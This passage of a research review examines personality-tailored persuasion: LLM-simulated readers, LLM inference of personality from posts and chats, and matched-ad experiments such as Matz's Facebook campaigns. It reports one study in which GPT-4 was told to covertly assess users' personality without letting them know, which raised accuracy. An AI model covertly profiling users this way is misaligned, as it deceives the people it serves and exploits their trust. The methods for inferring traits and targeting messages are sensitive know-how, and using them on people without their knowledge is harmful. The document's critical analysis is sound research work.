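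But this analysis would miss some effects of personality. The outcome was change in a fixed direction, such as towards supporting a basic income, and the statistical model didn't include which comments people had read. Suppose agreeable people move half a point towards whatever they read. Those who read supportive comments go up and those who read critical comments go down, so their average change is zero. The coefficient for agreeableness would be close to zero even though agreeable people are easier to persuade. The result is therefore good evidence that no trait pushed people strongly towards one side, but weak evidence about whether any trait makes people easier to persuade.

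The comment rankings come closer to the question that matters for tailoring, which is whether a model can tell what will work on whom. Each participant ranked the three comments by how convincing they were, and each model produced a ranking for the same participant. Pohl and colleagues compared the two with Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings:

$$\tau=\frac{N_c-N_d}{N}.$$

Three comments make $N=3$ pairs. The two rankings put $N_c$ of these pairs in the same order and $N_d$ in the opposite order. If they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, tau is 0.33. The models' average tau ranged from −0.036 to 0.020, and random rankings would usually give an average between about −0.04 and 0.04. So even with a full profile, no model predicted better than chance which comment a particular person would find most convincing. The models tended to choose the same comments whoever they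 were simulating, while the participants' own choices varied much more. However, these rankings measure perceived persuasiveness, not belief change.

Agreeableness passed the researchers' threshold as a predictor of simulated belief change for Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B, as did ethnicity and education for GPT-5.2. None of the three passed it for the human participants. Pohl and colleagues didn't test whether the simulated effects differed significantly from the human ones. Still, a plausible explanation is that the simulations reflected ideas about agreeable people that the models learned in training, rather than the participants' behavior.

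### Prior stance was the better guide

The models depended much more on the prior stance. In another test, Pohl and colleagues left it out and asked the models to guess it from the demographics, trait scores and familiarity with the topic. All six models guessed too few strong opinions. When the researchers used these guesses as the starting point for the second answer, every model's answers were significantly too high or too low overall. With the true prior stance, only Llama's had been.

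Prior stance also predicted how the participants themselves changed, partly because people at either end of the scale can move only one way and tend to give a less extreme answer the second time, even if nothing has persuaded them. Knowing a person's prior stance therefore improves a forecast without necessarily showing how open that person is to argument.

Familiarity with the topic was also a predictor in the human data. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a similar result for deceptive arguments written by language models, whose effects depended on people's prior stance, their knowledge of the topic and how much they cared about it. A persuader can ask about these things directly, and unlike an extraversion score, they are specific to the issue.

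People's views on other issues are less informative. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, used records of 5,775 people from a debating website. They gave nine fairly small models the older 80% of each person's stated beliefs and asked them to predict the rest. They removed any older belief that closely resembled one the models had to predict, so the models couldn't copy the answer. The average F1 score was 50.5% with no information about the person, 56.0% with demographics, 56.5% with the older beliefs and 57.8% with both.

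Older beliefs were only slightly more useful than demographics overall, and the difference varied by subject. Demographics improved predictions about politics and religion, and older beliefs added little more. For sports and entertainment, older beliefs helped but demographics hardly did. Malone and colleagues had no personality data and predicted what people believed, not how those beliefs changed. Their study suggests that general facts about a person can't easily replace knowing the person's stance on the issue.

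### Were agreeable and extraverted people easier to persuade?

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) gives personality a larger role. In the Talk2AI study, 770 Italian adults talked with one of four language models once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed the same topic every week, either climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. Participants filled in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire and reported how much they trusted language models and enjoyed effortful thinking ("need for cognition"). After each conversation, they used sliders to answer questions, including how much it had changed their views.

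The researchers started with 58 features of the participants and conversations, including age, education, the length of the participant's first message and the emotions in the text. They predicted the slider answers with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It explained 34% of the variance in reported opinion change, with a root mean squared error of about 25 points. Predicting the average for everyone would have given an error of about 31.

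Trust in language models contributed most to the predictions of opinion change. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition also reported more change. But Carrillo and colleagues don't say how much of the 34% came from the Big Five, so the figure can't be compared with the gains from adding a profile in the PUPPET study.

Carrillo and colleagues also measured belief change differently from other studies. They asked people how much they had changed instead of comparing their opinions before and after, and they interpret the answers more as a sense of having been influenced than as stable belief change. People who trust chatbots may be more willing to say that a chatbot influenced them, and agreeable people may say so to be polite. Participants also rated the strength of their initial arguments, and these ratings changed little from week to week. Nai and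 colleagues, who compared opinions before and after a counterargument, found that agreeable people were less likely to switch sides.

The 34% may also be too high. Carrillo and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, but they don't mention keeping all four of a participant's conversations in the same fold. If they split them across folds, the program could have recognised participants from details such as age and household size. The same problem may affect Lukin and colleagues' results.

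In a second analysis, Carrillo and colleagues fitted a linear mixed model, which estimates the effects of the measured features and gives each participant a personal baseline. The features explained 17% of the variance in reported change, and adding the personal baselines raised this to 55%. So participants differed in stable ways that the features didn't explain, and a program that recognised individual participants could use those differences. The random forest may have done so, but it can also find curved relationships and combinations of features that a linear model misses, which might account for some of the difference between 17% and 34%.

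The researchers also chose features by comparing cross-validation scores, and they mention no separate set of participants for the final test. Choosing features and reporting the score on the same data usually makes a program look better than it is. The Talk2AI data and code are public, so other researchers could repeat the analysis and hold out all the data from some participants for testing.

If the result holds up, it would be evidence of persuadability (the term $b$ in the model from the first section), not of a trait-by-message interaction. Carrillo and colleagues tested whether traits were associated with more reported change and whether this varied over the four weeks, but not whether different arguments worked best for people with different traits.

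### Why simulated readers can't replace people

If a language model could simulate a reader with a given personality, researchers could test thousands of tailored messages without recruiting anyone. These tests would be useful only if the simulated readers changed their minds when real readers do.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind, according to the poster, and the other had not received that acknowledgement. Eight models read the replies one at a time, took the role of the poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

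$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model and the poster agreed, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Half of the replies had succeeded, so $p_e$ is 0.5. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which means that the models were right between 54% and 59% of the time. They agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters, so asking several models and taking a vote wouldn't solve the problem. (The posters' own records are imperfect too, because a reply that counts as unsuccessful may have started a discussion that changed the poster's mind later.)

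The predictions also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it accepted too many replies, with 38% of its judgements being false acceptances and 8% false rejections. When Chen and colleagues asked it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, 9% were false acceptances and 38% false rejections. The replies were the same in both cases, so the choice of instructions could lead someone testing messages this way to conclude that readers are easy or hard to persuade.

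The arguments that worked on the models differed from those that worked on people. Posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply used words that weren't in the original post, while replies that stayed close to the post did better with the models. Purely emotional replies succeeded 42% of the time with posters and 24% of the time with the models, although there were only about 60 such replies. A company that used these models to choose between messages might reject some of the most effective ones.

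Chen and colleagues had no information about the posters' personalities, so they couldn't test whether a profile would help. Other researchers' work on personality in simulated conversations shows how easy it is to mistake a stereotype for a finding.

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to detect successful persuasion, the listener's personality and the persuader's strategy. They trained the probes on conversations that GPT-4o had written, then applied them to the charity conversations from *Persuasion for Good* and to a set of conversations between language models. The signs of successful persuasion were clearest near the middle of the charity conversations, when people typically said whether they would donate. In the conversations between models, they were clearest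 in the last turn or two, because the simulated listener usually stayed sceptical until the end and then decided. A persuader who practised on these simulated listeners would learn to expect a decision later than people typically made one in the charity conversations.

Jaipersaud and colleagues also found that low agreeableness scores from a probe could identify many of the people who wouldn't donate, especially in turns three to five. But the probe estimated agreeableness from what the person wrote, and someone refusing a request will sound disagreeable. In one conversation, the score fell sharply when the person only asked a question. The probe might therefore help detect refusal, but these results don't show that a disagreeable personality caused the refusal.

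The researchers report that extraversion was associated with emotional appeals in both sets of conversations, and note that Wang and colleagues had found the same. One of the two sets came from Wang and colleagues' own study, so this isn't independent confirmation. Both scores came from the probes, and they advise caution because extraversion was difficult to predict from the text. The correlation shows that the two scores tended to be high in the same conversations, but not that emotional appeals worked better on extraverts.

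Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, used no human participants. They gave language models invented identities, each with a high or low level of a Big Five trait, and had pairs of models debate 131 moral dilemmas for up to five rounds. Simulated characters with high openness or agreeableness reached agreement more often. Liu and colleagues note that this fits earlier research on people, and they suggest that models can learn psychologically realistic ways of persuading.

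An alternative explanation is that a model given the word "agreeable" produces behavior that fits the word's meaning. It would probably do so even if agreeable people were no easier to persuade, so we can't tell from the debates whether the result reflects a fact about people or a common belief about them. In the study by Pohl and colleagues, which also measured real people, agreeableness predicted the changes that two of the models simulated but not those that people made.

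The problem would be worse in a test of tailored messages. If a researcher asked a model to write an advert for agreeable people and then to respond to it as an agreeable reader, the advert and the response would both draw on the model's representation of agreeableness. The tailoring could then appear to work even if it had no effect on real readers.

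## Can a machine learn someone's personality without a questionnaire?

Most of the studies so far relied on questionnaires, but advertisers and campaigns can rarely get people to fill one in. They would have to infer personality from data they already hold, such as people's likes, writing or questions to a chatbot. Machines can do this better than chance, but the inferred scores typically correlate with questionnaire scores at only 0.2 to 0.4. Ordinary requests to a chatbot reveal even less about personality, which is easier to infer when the chatbot steers the conversation towards it.

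### Facebook Likes

Researchers traditionally collect questionnaire scores and digital records from the same people, fit a program that predicts the scores from the records, and then apply it to people who supply only a digital record. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, did this with the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. Likes were public by default at the time.

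They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered 1 if the person had clicked that Like and 0 if not. They then compressed the table with singular value decomposition, which replaces the columns with a smaller number of components (100 in this case), each a pattern of Likes that tend to occur together. If $C_1,\dots,C_{100}$ are a person's scores on the components, the predicted trait score is

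$$\hat t=\alpha+\beta_1C_1+\dots+\beta_{100}C_{100}.$$

Linear regression chooses the coefficients that bring $\hat t$ as close as possible to the questionnaire scores. A Like can help predict a trait even if it has no obvious link to it. For example, people who liked Hello Kitty tended to be high in openness and low in conscientiousness.

In ten-fold cross-validation, the predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and no more than 0.30 for the other three traits. Kosinski and colleagues consider Likes roughly as informative about openness as the questionnaire, because the openness scores of people who took it twice correlated at only 0.50. But that is low for a retest correlation (the BFI-2-S averaged 0.88), so the comparison makes Likes look more informative than they are.

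### Better than a spouse?

Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) compared this kind of program with people's Facebook friends. The program's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, and the friends' judgements at 0.49. According to Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (2015), the program needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

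"Better" means closer to how people rated themselves on a 100-item questionnaire. If someone says they are tidy and their spouse disagrees, the spouse is counted as wrong. The program also had the advantage of learning from thousands of self-ratings, whereas the spouse only filled in a form. The form had just ten items, which makes human judgements look less accurate than they are. If it was as reliable as the TIPI, which has a retest correlation of 0.72, correcting for this would raise a correlation of 0.49 to $0.49/\sqrt{0.72}$, or about 0.58, slightly higher than the program's.

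The same study offers better evidence for the program. Its judgements predicted outcomes such as substance use and physical health better than the human judges' did, and predicted some outcomes better than the self-ratings did. But Likes can reveal some of these outcomes directly, without any inference about personality. For example, someone who likes a politician's page reveals a political attitude.

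### Posts and reading habits

Later studies of social media found similar correlations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis that found average correlations of 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for openness, 0.35 for conscientiousness, 0.33 for neuroticism and 0.29 for agreeableness.

The evidence on reading habits is weaker. Kosinski and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted personality from web browsing logs, and they expect browsing histories to be about as revealing as Likes. But they measured only Likes. Although some of those Likes were for articles, the correlations may not hold for a list of everything someone reads.

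With language models, researchers no longer need to train a program specifically to rate personality. They can give the model some of a person's writing and ask for five trait scores. Peters and Matz tested this on Facebook posts in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023). The scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average correlation of 0.29 with users' self-ratings.

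Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, got lower figures from two years of posts by 1,214 Italians. They averaged the ratings of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which correlated with TIPI scores at between 0.13 (neuroticism) and 0.23 (extraversion). Correcting for the TIPI's unreliability raised the range to 0.18 to 0.31. The two models' ratings agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.58 to 0.83. Both models apparently associate similar ways of writing with extraversion, but these only loosely predict which people describe themselves as extraverted.

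The models also got the general level of some traits wrong. They rated nearly everyone too low on conscientiousness, and mainly for that reason their ratings were off by an average of 2.01 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 2.05 for random guesses. An advertiser could still use such scores to rank people against each other, but not to decide whether a given person is conscientious.

### Conversations with a chatbot

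A chatbot can ask users for the information it needs to judge their personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages with GPT-4, then fill in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. Some participants talked to a version instructed to work out their personality and "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them". Others talked to a version instructed to get to know the user, or to one told only to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then read each transcript and rated the user's personality.

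The average correlation was 0.44 for the version that probed for personality, 0.22 for the one that tried to get acquainted and 0.12 for the assistant. Participants found the probing version about as natural and pleasant as the acquaintance version, so they would have had little reason to notice that it was assessing them.

Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash for 20 short chats on set questions, such as whether the participant would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. Correlations between the chatbot's scores and the questionnaire's ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. The study had only 33 participants, so the 95% confidence interval for extraversion is wide, at about 0.30 to 0.77. Participants rated the two profiles as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, even though the profiles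 often disagreed, so people's sense that a profile fits them is not a good test of its accuracy.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer models aren't reliably better at this. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-5 mini read interviews with 518 people, averaging nearly 3,000 words each. Without special training, its best correlation was 0.16, for conscientiousness, and its correlation for extraversion was slightly negative. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had more success with commercial models, whose agreement with self-ratings Zhu and colleagues describe as moderate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Wright and colleagues' participants had talked more freely, in video diaries and accounts of their passing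 thoughts.

Zhu and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, its predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but it failed on openness. The conscientiousness figure is the highest such correlation in any of these studies. Both figures may be inflated, though, because the interviews came from five projects that asked different questions of different groups, including firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis. If firefighters rated themselves as more conscientious than students did, a model could score well just by recognising firefighters. A simpler program that Zhu and colleagues tested did no better with more training data, with an average correlation of 0.31 after 82 interviews and 0.27 after 414. That would make sense if it was mostly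 learning to tell the groups apart, although the researchers suggest that its fixed settings may be partly responsible.

In November 2026, researchers at Mainz University published a comparison of chatbots and human raters in the journal Scientific Reports. According to the university's *Chatbots with personality?*, six chatbots and ten people read self-descriptions in German, half written by 70 human participants and half by language models. Both groups could draw conclusions about the writers' traits, but the chatbots tended to rate the human writers higher in openness and self-esteem than the human raters did. Determining who was right would require comparing the ratings with the writers' own questionnaire scores, and the university's account gives no correlations between the two.

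Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, asked the model to rate its own confidence. It had trouble identifying texts that were unsuitable or too unrepresentative to support a judgement. A persuader who drops the profiles that the model rates with low confidence may therefore not remove many of the inaccurate ones.

### What these correlations mean in practice

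Suppose a program infers that someone is in the top half for extraversion. If inferred scores and questionnaire scores both follow a bell curve and correlate at $r$, the probability that the questionnaire also puts that person in the top half is

$$P=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time.

| Basis of the inference | Correlation | Share really in the top half |
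|---|---|---|
| Requests to GPT-4 as an assistant (Peters and colleagues) | 0.12 | 54% |
| Two years of posts, extraversion only (Marengo and colleagues) | 0.23 | 57% |
| A typical social media study | 0.30 | 60% |
| GPT-4 probing for personality (Peters and colleagues) | 0.44 | 65% |
| Likes in the 2015 study | 0.56 | 69% |

If a program's predictions have a typical correlation of 0.30 with people's actual scores, about 40 of every 100 people would get the message meant for the other half, which reduces whatever tailoring can gain. An advertiser can make fewer mistakes by tailoring only to extreme scores. About 71% of the people whom the program puts in the top tenth are really in the top half, but nine out of ten people then don't get the message.

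### Which traits, and whose?

Extraversion is usually among the easiest traits to infer, and openness is also relatively easy to infer from Likes and posts. Marengo and colleagues attribute this to visibility, since outsiders of any kind judge a trait better when it shows in behaviour. Agreeableness is often one of the hardest, which matters because some researchers have proposed it as a sign of persuadability.

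Which traits are easiest to infer depends on the method. Neuroticism was the hardest to infer from the Italian posts, but when GPT-4 probed for personality, the correlation for neuroticism was 0.46 or 0.64, depending on what the participants had been told to do. People may not post about their anxieties but may still describe them when asked. In Zhu and colleagues' interviews, the trained model did best on conscientiousness and agreeableness and worst on openness.

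Peters and colleagues checked whether accuracy differed by gender, age, race, education or income. Of 25 comparisons between correlations, two were significant at 0.05, about as many as would be expected by chance. Both concerned income. For conscientiousness, the correlation was 0.24 for people earning under $50,000 and 0.06 for those earning more, and the gap for agreeableness was similar. With groups of this size, a difference of less than about 0.17 would usually not reach significance, so the study can't rule out moderate differences.

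It did find clearer differences in how far the ratings were from people's own scores. GPT-4 underestimated conscientiousness by 1.18 points on a five-point scale for the older half of participants and by 0.87 for the younger half. A campaign that used the same cut-off for everyone would therefore wrongly class more of the older people as careless.

It's hard to say how much language matters. The correlations from Italian posts were lower than those in Peters and Matz's earlier Facebook study, but the posts came from different years and the Italians had filled in a very short questionnaire. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews further tests on short Czech texts and Chinese counselling dialogues, which also differ in much more than language. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need to collect the same kind of text and use the same questionnaire in several languages.

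### What could a chatbot with a memory add?

Some chatbots now keep information from past conversations. Schneier (2025), in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, relays a prompt that makes ChatGPT print its stored summary of a user, which includes past topics and a section of "Helpful User Insights". Such a history can easily be turned into a trait profile. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a system that infers personality, values and habits from up to 100 of a person's recent ChatGPT conversations, built to study how users react to such inferences.

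*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) tested how accurately personality can be inferred from real chat histories. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that 668 ChatGPT users in the US and UK supplied more than 62,000 chats, and that a model trained on them inferred traits with up to 60% accuracy. If the model had to place each user in one of two equal halves, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.31. If it had to choose among three equal groups, 60% would be more impressive, because guessing would be right only 33% of the time.

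Peters and colleagues suppose that longer or repeated conversations would improve the inferences, but they tested only one conversation per person. The Facebook data give some idea of what to expect from simply storing more text. If each year's inference correlates with the questionnaire at $\bar r$, and the inferences from any two years correlate at $\rho$, the average over $k$ years correlates with the questionnaire at

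$$r_k=\bar r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}.$$

For extraversion, $\bar r$ was about 0.20 and $\rho$ was 0.57. The formula gives 0.23 for two years, which is what Marengo and colleagues found. Even with unlimited years of data, the formula gives only 0.26, because the models keep making the same mistakes about the same people. Kosinski and colleagues also found diminishing returns from additional Likes.

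Demographic inferences from chat histories also level off early. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, removed explicit demographic statements from the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, then used Llama 3.3 70B to infer age, gender and country. Most of the information about gender and country was already in the first 5% of a history. The model relied on stereotypes, such as that technical questions come from men, and misclassified half of the women as men. The study didn't measure personality, but a model that relied on stereotypes about traits could likewise keep making the same errors, however much chat history it had.

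A chatbot's memory might be more useful for spreading questions over many conversations. Probing raised the average correlation from 0.12 to 0.44 within 15 messages, and a chatbot that talks to someone every week could probe a little at a time. This would plausibly produce a better profile than a single conversation, but none of these studies tested it.

A chatbot with a memory may also need a trait profile less. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages they collected. If a user has already told the chatbot what they think about a carbon tax, it has a record of their prior stance. In Pohl and colleagues' experiment, prior stance predicted belief change better than personality did.

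## Do messages written for a personality persuade better than mismatched ones?

In most experiments, people rate a message matched to their personality somewhat higher than a mismatched one, at least when the trait is openness or extraversion. The evidence that matching affects what people buy is weaker, and hardly any of the experiments measured whether messages changed people's beliefs.

Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen tested ads matched to personality in 2012, before language models could write them. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports that Hirsh and colleagues wrote ads that appealed to the motives psychologists associate with each Big Five trait, such as order and achievement for conscientious people and novelty for open people. The ads also explained what the product was good for. Ads that matched people's profiles were better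 at changing consumer attitudes, according to *LLM-Generated Ads*.

Jankovič, Kolenik and Pejović (2022), in *Can Personalization Persuade?*, used the same approach in a working phone app. For two weeks, 27 volunteers in their twenties set themselves goals and tasks, and the app sent them motivational notifications. For about half of the tasks, chosen at random, the notifications suited the user's dominant trait. Agreeable users, for example, got messages about harmony and shared goals, and neurotic users got messages about danger and uncertainty. Users rated the tailored notifications 3.71 out of 5 on average for how motivating they were, and the others 3.66. The difference was far from statistically significant, but with so few users, the study would usually have missed even a difference of half a point.

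### Purchases after matched ads on Facebook

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran a far larger test, with three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers target people by individual Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used a database of users' Likes and questionnaire scores to find Likes whose fans had unusually high or low average scores on a trait. For instance, they treated fans of "Stargate" as introverts and fans of "Making People Laugh" as extraverts.

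One campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women, with some ads written for extraverts and others for introverts. Another advertised a crossword app, with some ads written for people high in openness and others for people low in it. In both campaigns, each audience saw both kinds of ad. The table shows purchases or app installations per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the published counts.

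| Campaign and audience | Matching ad | Mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, less open people | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, more open people | 478 | 537 |

Women who saw a matching beauty ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one. That is about five more purchases for every 100,000 women reached, and the whole campaign led to only 390 purchases. Matching made no difference to the number of clicks. Most of the difference in purchases came from introverts. Among extraverts, one group made 117 purchases and the other made 90, which is not a significant difference on its own.

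Comparing matched ads with mismatched ones also overstates the value of matching to the retailer, who could have shown everyone the same ad. With equal numbers of introverts and extraverts, the introvert ad alone would have produced 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women, and matching would have produced 15.1. Matching would therefore have increased purchases by 11% over the introvert ad alone, compared with 54% over mismatched ads.

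In the crossword campaign, matching ads to personality would have gained nothing over showing everyone the better ad. Less open people installed the app more than twice as often after seeing the ad written for them. But more open people installed it slightly less often after seeing theirs, although this difference was not significant. The ad for less open people therefore did at least as well with both audiences, even though the trait-by-message interaction was highly significant. In the model from the first section, this happens when one ad's general advantage ($c$) is large compared with the interaction ($d$).

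The third campaign, which promoted a puzzle game to people who liked similar games, did include an untailored ad. This audience was more introverted than average. The company's standard ad advertised "intense action", while the tailored one read, "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The tailored ad produced 30% more clicks and 15% more installations. Because both ads were shown only to this more introverted audience, the main comparison can't show whether extraverts would also have preferred the gentler ad. Further analyses by Matz and colleagues suggest that the ad's general appeal doesn't fully explain the result.

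### Did Facebook choose who saw which ad?

The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook decided who within each audience saw which ad, based partly on the ad's content. According to *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024), this makes it impossible to separate the effect of an ad from the effect of the platform's targeting.

Suppose the wording of the beauty ads makes no difference, and only women who already want new make-up will buy any. If Facebook shows the introvert ad to a group in which 12% want make-up and the extravert ad to a group in which 8% do, the introvert ad will sell 50% more. An advertiser would probably credit the wording for the difference.

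*Discrimination Through Optimization* showed experimentally that Facebook skews delivery in this way. Even with neutral targeting, real ads for jobs and housing reached audiences that differed by gender and race. An ad's content and the advertiser's budget both contributed to the skew.

Unequal spending could have affected the crossword results. The cost per installation multiplied by the number of installations comes to about $240 for less open people shown the matching ad and about $100 for those shown the mismatched ad. For the beauty ads, all four combinations cost between about £940 and £990, so unequal spending can't explain those results.

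Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised the objection about random assignment in 2018, and Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's algorithms were highly unlikely to explain the effects. Their reply is reasonable, because an algorithm good at finding buyers should increase sales for every combination of ad and audience. To produce the pattern in the beauty campaign, it would have to find better buyers among introverts for the introvert ad and among extraverts for the extravert ad. The effects also remained when the researchers controlled for age and, in the crossword campaign, for gender.

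But Facebook's algorithm could produce that pattern. If it predicts that a quiet ad will appeal to people with quiet tastes, it will probably find more of them among introverts. The buyers would really prefer matching ads, but the campaign's results would exaggerate how much matching affects an average member of the audience. So the experiments are decent evidence that matching can affect purchases, but they don't reliably measure the size of the effect.

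### What is known about Cambridge Analytica?

Many people first heard of personality targeting through Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) describes how the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success at exploiting voters' psychological vulnerabilities to sway them. The company closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations.

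The company clearly had personal data to work with. The researcher Alex Kogan supplied some of it, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Weapons of Mass Persuasion*. Kosinski, whose work on Likes had shown that such profiling was possible, never worked for the company, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Likes contain some information about personality, but the scores inferred from them are often wrong.

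No one knows whether trait-based messages from Cambridge Analytica changed anyone's vote. Simchon and colleagues consider the company's actual impact hard to determine and its early claims most likely exaggerated. In 2017, Matz and colleagues were similarly cautious about media reports that one of the presidential campaigns had used psychological profiles to discourage people from voting. A British parliamentary committee later condemned targeting that plays on people's fears and prejudices, but it was judging how invasive the practice is and did not measure its effect.

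The election result also doesn't show whether the messages worked. Researchers would need to compare voters who received them with similar voters who didn't. The Facebook experiments are not a good substitute, because people may feel much more strongly about a presidential candidate than about a crossword app.

### Seven studies of messages written by GPT models

Matz also led the 2024 research behind the iPhone example in the first section. It consisted of seven studies with 1,788 participants in total, and six of the studies tested Big Five traits.

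In Studies 1a, 1b and 2, participants compared two ads that GPT models had written for opposite ends of a trait. The table gives the standardised coefficient for each trait. A positive coefficient means that people who scored higher on the trait leaned further towards the ad written for high scorers, and an asterisk marks a significant result.

| Study | Participants | Product | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
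|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 120 | iPhone | 0.36* | 0.29* | 0.40* | −0.17 |
| 1b | 471 | iPhone | 0.16* | 0.20* | 0.29* | 0.00 |
| 2 | 192 | Nike sneakers | 0.19* | 0.08 | 0.19* | 0.00 |

Openness and extraversion predicted people's preferences every time, conscientiousness did so only for the iPhone, and agreeableness never did. Study 1b used the same ads as Study 1a with about four times as many people, and all three significant coefficients were smaller. Its estimates are more precise, so they are probably the better guide. Study 1b also told some participants that an AI had written the ads, and others that it had tailored them to personalities. Neither disclosure made a significant difference. (Explicit warnings about microtargeting also failed to remove its advantage in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.)

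Matz and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result with agreeableness. One is that agreeable people respond to persuasion whatever the message. This doesn't explain much, because someone who is easily persuaded can still prefer one ad to another. The other is that agreeable people care about altruism and harmony, which none of the messages mentioned. If so, agreeableness might matter for a different product or cause.

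Study 2 also tested two other kinds of profile. Messages about exercise that suited people's regulatory focus (whether they mainly pursue gains or avoid losses) had no significant advantage. Speeches about climate action did better when they appealed to people's moral values, but only for loyalty, fairness and authority, three of the five values tested.

Study 3a was closer to ordinary advertising because people saw ads one at a time rather than comparing opposite ones. Each of the 192 participants rated four iPhone ads, each suited to people high in a different trait, and said after each ad how much they would pay for the phone. Since some people give higher ratings or have more money to spend, the researchers removed what each person's answers had in common across the ads. More extraverted people rated the extravert ad higher (a coefficient of 0.35), and each standard deviation of extraversion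 went with a $33 higher price for the phone in that ad. More open people also rated the ad that suited them higher (0.24), but the corresponding $19 increase in price was not quite significant.

In Study 3b, 196 people read the climate speeches one at a time. More liberal people rated speeches based on liberal values higher and offered more money to politicians who used them, but people one standard deviation more liberal offered only about $2 more, out of a possible $100.

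Study 3c, which Matz and colleagues preregistered, is the strictest of these tests of matching. In this experiment, described in the first section, each of 320 people saw only one of the two iPhone ads. The interaction between extraversion and ad type was significant for ratings (0.25) but not for price (0.04). The climate speeches gave similar results, with an interaction between political ideology and speech type of 0.23 for ratings and 0.08 for donations.

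The effect on price may have disappeared in Study 3c because participants had no other ad to compare theirs with. Participants in Study 3a could express a preference by naming a higher price for one ad, even though the phone was the same. In Study 3c, people's budgets and feelings about iPhones probably mattered far more than the wording. The sample of 320 may also have been too small to detect a modest effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the price interaction runs from −0.19 to 0.27. Still, people often see an ad without seeing its alternative, so Study 3c is the better guide to what an advertiser could expect.

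Study 4, described in the first section, compared generic ads with ads written for each person's most unusual trait. Each of the 297 participants saw a personalised and a generic ad for each of two products, a weekend in Rome and Nike sneakers, in random order. The table shows the personalised ad's advantage, first among people who had not yet seen the other version, then when the same person had seen both.

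| Product and outcome | First ad only | Both ads |
|---|---|---|
| Rome, rating out of 7 | 0.43* | 0.24* |
| Rome, amount willing to spend | $117* | $58* |
| Sneakers, rating out of 7 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Sneakers, amount willing to spend | $5 | $2 |

The personalised Rome ads did significantly better on both measures, but the personalised sneaker ads did not do significantly better on either. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip has more aspects to tailor than a pair of sneakers, since an ad can offer museums to one reader and nightlife to another. They also cite evidence that matching works better for expensive products, because buyers worry more about making the wrong choice.

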